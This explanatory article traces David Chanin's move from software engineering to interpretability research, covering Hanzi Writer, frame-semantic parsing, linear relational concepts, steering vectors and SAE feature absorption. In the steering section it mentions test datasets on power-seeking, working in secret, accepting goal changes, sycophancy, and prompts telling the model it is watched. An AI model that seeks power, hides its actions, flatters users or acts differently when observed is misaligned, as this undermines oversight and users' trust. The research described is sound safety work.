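# David Chanin: from software engineering to interpretability research at UCL

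## Who is David Chanin, and how did they move from software engineering to research?

David Chanin is a software engineer who became a machine learning researcher at University College London (UCL). Chanin is best known for work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that researchers train to split a language model's internal numbers into parts that a person can name. With several groups of co-authors, Chanin found that SAEs can give a wrong picture of what a model represents, because a part that seems to track one property may miss some cases of it or mix it with another property. Chanin publishes code and blog posts as "chanind", and the Hugging Face page *David Chanin* links that handle to their name and personal site.

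The main dates are these:

- September 2014: Chanin opens the code repository for Hanzi Writer, a tool for learners of Chinese, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Hanzi Writer*.
- May 2021: they open a project on word vectors, which Ecosyste.ms also dates. Its front page later carries a notice that they want to start a doctorate in 2022.
- May 2022: they describe a new language parser in a blog post, *FrameNet Parsing with Transformers* (2022).
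- March 2023: they release two language-processing papers from UCL.
- 2024: they publish a paper on linear relational concepts, which the ACL Anthology page *David Chanin* places at the conference NAACL, and a joint paper on steering vectors at the conference NeurIPS.
- 2025: NeurIPS accepts their paper on feature absorption, a project from the London research programme LASR Labs, and the conference ICML accepts SAEBench, a joint benchmark for SAEs. ML Anthology's *Chanin, David* lists both. The bibliography page *David Chanin* adds preprints from May and August on two further SAE failures; several of their later SAE studies came out of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

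### Hanzi Writer and the word-vector projects

Hanzi Writer is a free JavaScript library that shows learners how to write Chinese characters stroke by stroke and quizzes them on it. According to the project's home page, *Stroke Order Animation and Practice Quizzes*, the library supports more than 9,000 simplified and traditional characters and is 10 kilobytes when compressed. The stroke data comes from another open-source project, Make Me a Hanzi.

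To judge whether a learner's stroke in the quiz has the right shape, Chanin used the Fréchet distance between two curves. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, each at a varying pace, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. On its own, this measure would penalise a learner for drawing a correct stroke too small or in the wrong corner. The code therefore spaces points evenly along both curves, then shifts and scales the curves to a common position and size before measuring the distance. The similarity score is 1 − d/L, where d is the Fréchet distance and L is the length of the longer curve, so identical shapes score 1. Chanin later released this code as a separate library, Curve Matcher.

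The Hanzi Writer repository had 3,688 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) and 570 forks (copies developers make to change the code) by February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. The library's undated page on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, is titled *hanzi-writer* and lists 1,140 downloads a week. That probably understates the library's use, because it leaves out websites that load it from somewhere else. Chanin was still changing the code in November 2024, ten years after starting it.

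Much less is certain about their salaried jobs. Two directory pages, Weekday's *David Chanin* and me.sh's *David Chanin*, describe a software engineer of that name who worked at Quizlet, Hillary for America, Operator and EF Education First and has degrees from Georgia Tech and Stanford. Neither page connects that person to chanind, and the two may well share one source.

Chanin's own projects show the turn towards research more clearly. In chanind's *reddit-words*, they worked with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The tool takes two words that differ in one understandable way, such as "east" and "west", and subtracts one vector from the other to get a direction. It then ranks the rest of the vocabulary by how far each word lies along that direction.

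A companion project, the undated *Word2vec Gender Bias Explorer*, does the same for gender. It takes nine pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", extracts the main direction in which the pairs differ, and scores every word in a sentence along that direction. Chanin wrote that they had read a well-known paper on removing gender bias from word vectors and wanted to do something fun with the idea. Their sample output for "She is a nurse" scores "she" at −1 and "nurse" at −0.18, both on the female side, but it also scores "is" at 0.22 on the male side, further from zero than "nurse". A direction named for one concept can evidently pick up other things as well, and much of Chanin's later research concerns that problem in language models.

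Chanin described the career change most plainly on the front page of *reddit-words*, where they wrote that they were interested in a PhD in natural language processing in 2022 and offered to work with researchers in the meantime. They gave no reason for the move.

### The doctorate and the 2023 papers

Chanin probably began at UCL in 2022, as planned. Their university email address in the 2023 papers contains the number 22, and UCL normally includes a student's year of enrolment in the address. It is less clear who supervised the doctorate. Anthony Hunter of UCL's computer science department is the most likely candidate because he co-authored one of the two 2023 papers and, with Oana-Maria Camburu, the 2024 paper on linear relational concepts, but co-authorship alone does not prove that he was the supervisor.

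The first of the 2023 papers, *FrameNet Parsing with Transformers*, began with practical problems in existing software. It concerns frame semantics, which describes the meaning of a sentence as a set of standard situations, called frames, each with its own roles. In "Sergey dodged the flower pot that Larry threw in disgust", the word "dodged" triggers a Dodging frame, and the flower pot fills the role of the bad thing to avoid. FrameNet, a long-running public database, catalogues the frames along with annotated sentences. Chanin reported that the best open-source parser, Open Sesame, was hard to install and that its models worked properly only on the computer that had trained them. A newer parser used T5, a Google language model that turns one string of text into another, but its developers had released no code. Chanin set out to combine the two and make the result installable with a single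 command.

The parser runs T5 three times on each sentence. For "It was no use trying the lift", the first pass marks "trying" and "lift" as triggers. The second pass assigns each trigger a frame, which is an attempt by some means for "trying" and a connecting part of a building for "lift". The third pass finds the words that fill each frame's roles.

The second pass is hard if the model has to pick a frame from the whole FrameNet catalogue, so Chanin (2023), in *Open-source Frame Semantic Parsing*, gave it hints. FrameNet lists words that tend to evoke each frame. The program reduces the trigger to its stem, looks it up in those lists and adds the matching frames to the prompt. For "trying", this leaves seven candidates, including Attempt, Tasting and Try_defendant.

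Training data was scarce, with fewer than 6,000 fully annotated sentences. Chanin first trained T5 on PropBank, a similar dataset, then on about 100,000 FrameNet examples that each have a single frame marked, and finally on the full annotations. An early version also overfit to the clean text in its training data, and it often repeated itself and produced nonsense when a sentence had no full stop. Chanin therefore added misspellings, synonyms, lower-case text and missing punctuation to the training sentences.

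The scores below are F1 scores on the same test sentences. F1 combines precision (the share of the parser's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the parser finds), and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Open Sesame | Chanin's parser, May 2022 | Chanin's parser, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding triggers | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Choosing frames | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
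| Filling roles | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The gain in filling roles is large and brought the parser close to the 0.76 of the best systems whose models were not public. The leads of one or two hundredths on the other tasks mean little. Chanin ran no significance test on the comparison of training methods, where the differences were about as small. The extra training stages added one or two hundredths per task, and the deliberate errors lowered the score for filling roles by one hundredth. They kept the errors anyway to help the parser handle messy real text. The parser had a far smaller audience than Hanzi Writer, with 62 stars in Ecosyste.ms' listing, *frame-semantic-transformer*.

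*Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning*, the other paper from March 2023, says more about what Chanin wanted from AI systems. In it, Chanin and Hunter (2023) argued that deep learning models are largely black boxes, and that this is worst on contested social questions, where models had already picked up racial and gender biases. By contrast, a person can trace how a system built on logical rules reached a conclusion and delete a bad rule. But such rules are brittle, because a rule about a "father" fails on a sentence about a "dad" unless someone has specified that the words are equivalent. Their system keeps the rules but matches words by similarity of meaning.

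It draws its rules from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of more than 290,000 everyday rules of thumb, each with a situation to which it applies. A parser first turns rule and situation into Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph of a sentence's concepts that drops details such as tense and articles. The system then rewrites the graphs as logic. "It's rude to hang up on someone" becomes

hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → BAD(H)

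or in words: if H is a hanging-up and its target S is someone, then H is bad. "Hanging up on my cousin" becomes a list of facts, and a theorem prover tries to derive BAD from them. To do so it must match "hang-up" with "hanging" and "someone" with "person". It compares vectors for the two words, taken from the language model RoBERTa, and accepts a match above a threshold of roughly 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof is only as good as its weakest match.

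Sentences with the same meaning often produce graphs of different shapes. For example, a rule about dogs should apply to a white dog, but "white" adds a node, so the match fails. Chanin and Hunter therefore let the system merge neighbouring nodes and average their vectors, unless the merge would include a negation or break a link between two mentions of the same thing.

They tested the system on 10,000 pairs of rules and situations. The system was supposed to prove each rule's verdict from the matching situation, but not the verdict of another rule chosen at random. Merging up to six nodes raised recall considerably and barely lowered precision. Recall was very low when the graphs allowed few merges. The test was also lenient, because a random rule about birthday presents is easy to tell apart from a situation about an ex's sister. The system could not handle opposites either, so it could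 not infer that a gift that "isn't too big" may be small.

Chanin and Hunter wrote that existing methods for interpreting neural networks give at best hints about what influences a model's output, and no direct way to change bad behaviour. One of the methods they cited finds a direction for a human concept inside a network, much as *reddit-words* had done for word vectors. Chanin's next papers used that approach in large language models.

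### The ideas behind the later research

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose each has only two, so we can draw them on paper.

A feature is a human-understandable property that the model represents, such as "starts with S". Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so the further an activation reaches in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. This direction doesn't have to match a single neuron, which is one number in the activation vector. Neurons are often poor units of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions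 in Language Models*.

Let the toy model represent three features:

- "starts with S", in the direction (1, 0)
- "is an animal", in the direction (−0.5, 0.87)
- "is a number", in the direction (−0.5, −0.87)

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so the model fits in a third by letting them overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the overlap makes the features interfere with each other. The activation for "sofa" is (1, 0). "Snake" starts with S and is an animal, so its activation is the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87). Along the S direction, "sofa" has a value of 1 but "snake" has a value of only 0.5, because the animal direction points partly the other way. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so the interference between any two of them can be slight.

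A researcher who already knows which property to look for can often detect it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. In the toy model, a probe for "starts with S" could measure each activation along (1, 0) and classify as positive any value above 0.25. That would include "sofa" at 1 and "snake" at 0.5, and exclude "cat" and "nine", both at −0.5. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Chanin's co-authors on SAEBench, told 80,000 Hours that probes are simple, boring and effective. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a vector in the same direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. For example, adding (1, 0) to the activation for "cat" produces exactly the activation for "snake".

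A probe needs labels, and so it finds only what somebody thought to label. An SAE works without them. GreaterWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* describes it as an unsupervised way to break activations into a sum of interpretable components. The standard SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a value for each of its units, which are called latents:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

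W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A latent fires when its value is above zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction of its own and adds these directions up, each multiplied by the latent's value, to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Suppose training has gone well, so that the toy SAE has one latent for each of the three features, with the right directions in both halves and offsets of zero.

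| Token | Activation | Latents that fire | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | (1, 0) | S: 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| cat | (−0.5, 0.87) | animal: 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 |
| nine | (−0.5, −0.87) | number: 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 |
| snake | (0.5, 0.87) | S: 0.5, animal: 0.5 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |

L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token. Here one latent fires on each of three tokens and two fire on the fourth, so L0 is 1.25. A real SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, but only dozens fire on a typical token.

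Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, shown in the last column of the table. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the latents' values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. With λ at 0.1, the two terms add up to 0.1 for "sofa" and 0.35 (0.25 + 0.1) for "snake". A larger λ generally lowers L0 and makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. Researchers also hold the decoder's directions to a fixed length, because shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions to match would otherwise lower the penalty.

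A researcher or another language model names the latents afterwards, by reading the passages on which each one fires and looking for what they have in common. If every passage contains a word that starts with S, "starts with S" seems a fair name. But the loss has no term for how well the latent matches that name. It falls whenever the SAE rebuilds activations more accurately, or with fewer and weaker latents, and a latent that ignores some of the words that start with S may lower the loss more than one that fires on all of them.

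## What did Chanin's first interpretability papers find about concept directions and steering?

In their first papers on how large language models work internally, Chanin and their co-authors started from concepts that a person had already chosen, looked for the matching directions without using SAEs, and checked whether adding them to activations changed what the model wrote.

### Directions taken from relations

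In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023), Chanin, Hunter and Camburu tried to get the direction for a concept such as "located in France" from the model's own computation. The usual way is to train a linear probe on the activations of cities inside and outside France. They pointed out that such a probe may pick up something that only correlates with being in France and miss the feature that affects the model's answer.

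Their method splits a statement into a subject, a relation and an object. In "Paris is located in the country of France", the subject is "Paris" and the object is "France". Earlier in 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues had found that a model's path from subject to object is often close to a linear map:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation at the last token of "Paris" in a middle layer, and o is the activation for "France" in a later layer. The method estimates the weights W by measuring how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly, then averaging the results over about 20 prompts with different cities. The offset b accounts for the remaining difference between the map's output and the model's. The method uses the same map for every country in the relation.

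Chanin and colleagues then ran the map backwards, from the country to the city:

v = W†(o − b)

They averaged v over the training prompts whose answer is France and scaled the average to length 1. The result, which they called a linear relational concept, is a direction for "located in France" in the space of city activations.

W† is only a partial inverse of W because an exact inverse can amplify noise. Suppose W doubles the first number of an activation and divides the second by 100, and o − b for France is (2, 0.03). An exact inverse gives (1, 3), so the 0.03, which may be noise, dominates the direction. Inverting only the strongest part of W gives (1, 0). Activations in Meta's Llama 2 7B have 4,096 numbers, and the method worked best with only about 200 components of W.

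Hernandez and colleagues had used only the object's first token, at the model's final layer, so their map could not distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". Chanin and colleagues averaged over all of the object's tokens at an earlier layer.

They tested the directions on a dataset of 47 relations, leaving out any question the model got wrong and one-to-one relations such as capital cities. To measure accuracy, they predicted the country whose direction best matched a city's activation. To test causality, they subtracted the France direction from "Paris" at every layer and added the Germany direction. The edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows the share of successes, averaged over relations. The probe is a support vector machine, a standard type.

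| Method | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relational concept | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Same, with first token and final layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average activation per object | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The causal result is stronger than the accuracy result. The new directions beat the probe on causality by a statistically significant margin on both models, but their accuracy gain is solid only on Llama 2. On GPT-J, an older open model, the probe was significantly more accurate in one of five random splits of the data and about equally accurate in two others. The changes to the earlier method improved accuracy but not causality.

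Chanin and colleagues could not explain one odd result. When they estimated the map from a single example, accuracy was 0.31 if that example had the same object as the direction they wanted (a French city for the France direction) and 0.69 if it had a different object.

The method also assumes that a model that answers correctly has stored the fact at the subject, which may be false. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood, so a correct answer can be a guess from the surname. Some relational information is also found elsewhere in the prompt. Wang (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found activations at the last token that carried only the relation, and could transfer them to other prompts.

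### How to make a steering vector

Swapping the France direction for the Germany one is a kind of steering. The more common method, contrastive activation addition, compares activations for pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest, and it needs no map between layers.

The documentation for Steering Vectors, an open-source library that Chanin helped build, includes an example about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A user says they believe in healing crystals and asks whether the model does too. Option A is to agree, and option B is to say there is no evidence. One text ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B". The program records the activation for each text and subtracts the "B" activation from the "A" activation.

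Suppose the first number in a toy activation tracks sycophancy and the second tracks the option's letter, positive for A and negative for B. In another pair, the sycophantic option is B.

| Pair | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals, sycophantic option is A | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Another question, sycophantic option is B | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |
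| Average | | | (2, 0) |

The average difference, (2, 0), is the steering vector. Researchers shuffle the order of the options so that the letter cancels out, as it does here. Adding the vector should make the model's answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it should make them less so.

Earlier code for steering replaced layers of the model with custom wrappers, which someone had to write anew for each type of model. According to its *About* page, the Steering Vectors library instead uses hooks, which are functions that the software package PyTorch runs during the model's computation and that can alter a layer's output without changing the model's structure. In an undated comment, chanind wrote that the library was meant to "work automatically out-of-the-box on any LLM on huggingface", the main site for sharing open models, and that it had a narrower focus on steering than some alternatives.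 Chanin also released a separate library for the first paper's method, described in Linear-Relational's *A library for working with Linear Relational Embeddings*.

### How often steering backfires

Most early studies of steering reported average effects, which can hide many failures. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) looked at individual inputs. Daniel Tan is listed first and Chanin second, and the paper credits them as equal contributors but does not specify their individual contributions. The other authors are Aengus Lynch, Brooks Paige, Dimitrios Kanoulas and Robert Kirk, all of UCL, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI, with whom Chanin later worked on SAEs. ML Anthology also lists a 2024 ICML workshop version that preceded the NeurIPS paper.

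The team tested 40 datasets, most of them about a behaviour or attitude such as seeking power, accepting changes to one's goals or being interested in science. Their two main models were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. A typical question gives the model a statement about working better in secret and two answers to choose from, "Yes" and "No", labelled A and B in random order.

To measure the effect, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They did this with the steering vector multiplied by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the differences. They called the slope steerability. If the difference in scores rises steadily from −3 to 3 over that range, steerability is 6/3, or 2. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely.

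Steering backfired on some inputs for every behaviour, and on almost half the inputs for several. Tan and colleagues gave no average over all the datasets. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes a range of 30–50% of inputs to them, but that figure isn't in their text. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) give a better estimate in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Using the same Llama model and 36 datasets of the same kind, they found that adding the vector moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

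Part of the trouble came from the answer format. Although the team had balanced the letters and the Yes/No answers in the training data, a vector often worked much better when the desired answer had one letter rather than the other. The better letter depended on the dataset. It was B for accepting a neutral change of goals and A for one of the self-awareness datasets. The vectors also generally leaned towards "Yes". These two biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Cancelling out the answer format in the training data, as in the toy example, is evidently not enough, because the same vector can still have different effects on differently formatted questions.

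The team then extracted a vector under ordinary instructions and applied it after adding a line to the prompt, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviours that were easy to steer before the change mostly stayed easy to steer. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Steering was weaker on average after the change, particularly for Qwen.

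The same behaviours also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77 under ordinary prompts. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. A vector tended to transfer better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. This link was fairly weak, but it is a drawback for using steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

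All these results come from multiple-choice questions, and mainly from two models that are now old. Earlier work had found that steering generally has similar effects on multiple-choice answers and free-form text, but Tan and colleagues listed the multiple-choice format as a limitation.

### What later studies found

The basic finding has held up. Braun and colleagues' study is a close follow-up on one of the same models, so it adds little evidence about other systems. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models, many of which showed no improvement.

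Researchers now understand more about why steering fails. Braun and colleagues found that a steering vector works better when the activation differences from individual pairs point the same way. If the differences scatter, their average, which is used as the vector, describes few of them well, and there may be no single direction for the behaviour. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of this separation track steerability across several model families. Researchers can therefore spot some bad vectors before using them.

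Whether steering is worth using depends on the alternatives, but Tan and colleagues had not compared it with simply asking the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*, for 500 concepts on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

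| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best finetuning method | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

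Prompting was easily the best at steering. The difference between averages, essentially the method that Tan and colleagues had tested, was best at detection but far behind at steering. The probe had an even wider gap between detection and steering. These results support the worry behind Chanin's first paper that a direction can identify a concept very well and still have little effect on the model's output.

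The poor scores for SAEs are partly due to how Wu and colleagues chose the latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the steering score by picking latents for their effect on the output. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and name latents, and came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method that had scored 0.615 on AxBench.

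The broadest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods, again on Gemma 2, and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Some newer steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but any that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues also ran a harsher version of the changed-prompt test, switching from English to four other languages. On the smaller model, the difference between averages brought out the concept about as well as before, with a gain of 0.31 points in both cases, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points. They still see a use for steering because users can adjust its strength and push a concept harder than a prompt can, if they accept the side effects.

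## What is feature absorption, and how did Chanin's team find it?

Feature absorption occurs when an SAE latent seems to track a general property but fails to fire on some cases of it, because a more specific latent supplies its direction instead. For example, a "starts with S" latent may fire on most words that begin with S but not on "short", because a latent for the word "short" supplies the S direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024), after testing how well SAE latents could identify the first letter of a word.

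### LASR Labs and Joseph Bloom

The project came out of LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), a programme in which participants do research in supervised teams. In the 2024 round, Chanin worked with James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar, and the paper lists all four as equal contributors. Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised them, according to their LessWrong summary, *[Paper] A is for Absorption*.

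By then Bloom and Chanin were also maintaining SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs and running them on language models. The paper credits the library to them and Curt Tigges, and the team used it to train some of their own SAEs. Chanin has since announced several additions, including a training method that Anthropic had described without publishing sample code.

### A test with known answers

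It is hard to tell whether a latent has missed a case, because nobody has a full list of the features in a language model. Spelling largely avoids this problem, because anyone can see which letter a token starts with and label every token correctly. Google's Gemma 2 2B is also good at naming the first letter when asked.

The team gave Gemma a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one about "dog". They recorded the activation at the token "dog" and ran it through SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0 values.

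For each letter, Chanin's team trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and kept the rest for testing. They picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Usually one or two latents stood out. A different way of picking latents gave nearly the same results, so a bad choice of latent probably doesn't explain the later findings.

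No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. At low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they caught more words but also gave more false positives. The best L0 was the lowest one for rare letters such as Z and around 30 to 50 for the others.

Some gap between the probes and the SAEs was to be expected, since only the probes had trained on the labels. The more troubling finding was that a latent could fail to activate on a few ordinary words for no apparent reason.

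### The case of "short"

In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S word except "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount in the S direction.

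To see whether the model used that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed only the part of latent 1085 that lay along the S direction and repeated the test. Zeroing the latent no longer had a large effect, which is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter from that part and not from something else about the word "short".

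Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one general latent becomes several narrower ones as an SAE gets wider. For example, the team found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. A person can still name both latents and use them together. With absorption, the general latent still has a plausible name, but it doesn't activate on some inputs that the name covers.

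In a forum discussion of the paper, Bloom noted that the probe's success suggests the model does represent the first letter of the missed words. Absorption therefore reflects how SAEs obscure a model's workings, not how the model works.

### How common is it?

The team turned the "short" case into a rule for counting absorption:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. There may be more than one, so they added another latent whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
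2. Collect the tokens that the probe gets right but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Zero the other latents and find the one with the largest effect on the model's answer. (The team used a faster approximation for this step.)
4. Count the token as absorbed if that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe gets right. The team chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but the exact values matter little. In a typical case, the absorbing latent has an effect above 6 and the others are well below 0.5, so any threshold from 0.5 to 3 would give similar results.

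Chanin and colleagues plotted the absorption rate for each SAE but gave no overall figure. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in SAEs with lower L0. The rate varied a lot between letters but showed no clear pattern by layer. They also found absorption in SAEs they had trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

These counts are probably too low. The rule misses cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17. By then Gemma has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it produces its answer, so zeroing a latent at the word has little effect.

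### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word snake" has the direction (0, 1). The directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition. The activation for "sofa" is (1, 0) and for "snake" it is (1, 1).

An SAE with one latent for each feature rebuilds "snake" by firing both latents at 1. Suppose a merged latent replaces the snake latent, and its decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71), which also has length 1. The merged latent rebuilds (1, 1) on its own by firing at 1.41.

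| Token | Separate latents | Total | With a merged latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | S: 1 | 1 | S: 1 | 1 |
| snake | S: 1, snake: 1 | 2 | merged: 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both activations exactly, so the reconstruction error is zero for each. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the totals, so it is lower for the merged version.

The merged version works only if the S latent is 0 on "snake". With encoder weights of (1, −1), the latent's value is 1 on "sofa" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "snake". Its decoder direction is still (1, 0), so it looks like a perfect "starts with S" latent to anyone who checks only the decoder.

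Merging the latents lowers the sparsity penalty even when the two features differ in strength. If the general feature is c times as strong as the specific one, the penalty is 1 + c for separate latents and √(1 + c²) for the merged one, a formula given in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026). The merged penalty is smaller for any positive c.

The final version of the absorption paper has a more general proof. Call the general feature f₁ and the specific one f₂. They have length 1 and are at right angles, and f₂ never appears without f₁. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

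- The general latent has encoder f₁ − δf₂ and decoder f₁.
- The specific latent has encoder f₂ and decoder f₂ + δf₁.

When only f₁ is present, the general latent fires at 1 and the specific one is silent. When both are present, the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, and the SAE rebuilds

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ. Let p₁₁ be the share of activations with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The average total activation is then

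p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The loss falls steadily as δ rises, so it is lowest at full absorption. If 5% of activations have both features and 20% have only the general one, full absorption lowers the total from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the merged decoder direction grow longer than 1, so it understates the sparsity penalty under absorption in a standard SAE. When both features are active, the proof's penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1, but with directions of length 1 it would fall only to 1.41. The conclusion still holds, because the corrected penalty, 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), also decreases all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

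A more serious limit is that the proof compares only SAEs of this one form. It shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will always produce absorption. An earlier version of the argument appeared in *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a post on Chanin's LessWrong profile, with a remark that the argument might be obvious to people in the field.

### Toy models and tied SAEs

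The team also trained SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* starts with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could appear only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature as the theory predicts, and a single latent fired with an activation of 1.42 where two should have fired.

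Absorption was partial in an experiment where the general feature's strength varied. A merged latent has a fixed mix of the two features, so it can't adjust when their relative strengths change, and the general latent fired weakly to make up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.20, but when the general feature dropped to 0.75, it didn't fire. Absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and a stronger sparsity penalty made it worse.

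Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a batch TopK SAE, which has no penalty on total activation and instead limits the average number of latents that fire, so the penalty isn't the only cause. Firing one latent for two features leaves room for another latent to fire, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

In all these cases, the general latent's encoder excluded the specific feature but its decoder did not. An obvious remedy was a tied SAE, which has to use the same direction for its encoder and decoder. In the toy model, this removed absorption completely. It also worked with ten features represented in nine dimensions, although the SAE could no longer reconstruct the activations perfectly.

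The remedy worked less well on a real model. The follow-up post *Broken Latents* reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something like it, and suggests the number of latents as a likely reason. In a toy model with 20 independent features, a tied SAE with five latents recovered the five features that mattered most for reconstruction. In the next experiment, two of those five features always appeared with a general feature that had no latent of its own. The latents for those two features each took in part of the general feature and a negative amount of each other, probably to avoid counting the general feature twice when both fired.

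Tied SAEs still gave the right answer when they had more latents than features, but SAEs for language models almost certainly have too few latents, according to the post. One possible fix in the post is an extra penalty on weak activations, which solved the problem in some toy models but hadn't worked well on real ones. Matryoshka SAEs train small groups of latents to rebuild the activation on their own, but an experiment with a single latent cast doubt on whether this would solve absorption entirely.

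### From a workshop paper to a benchmark

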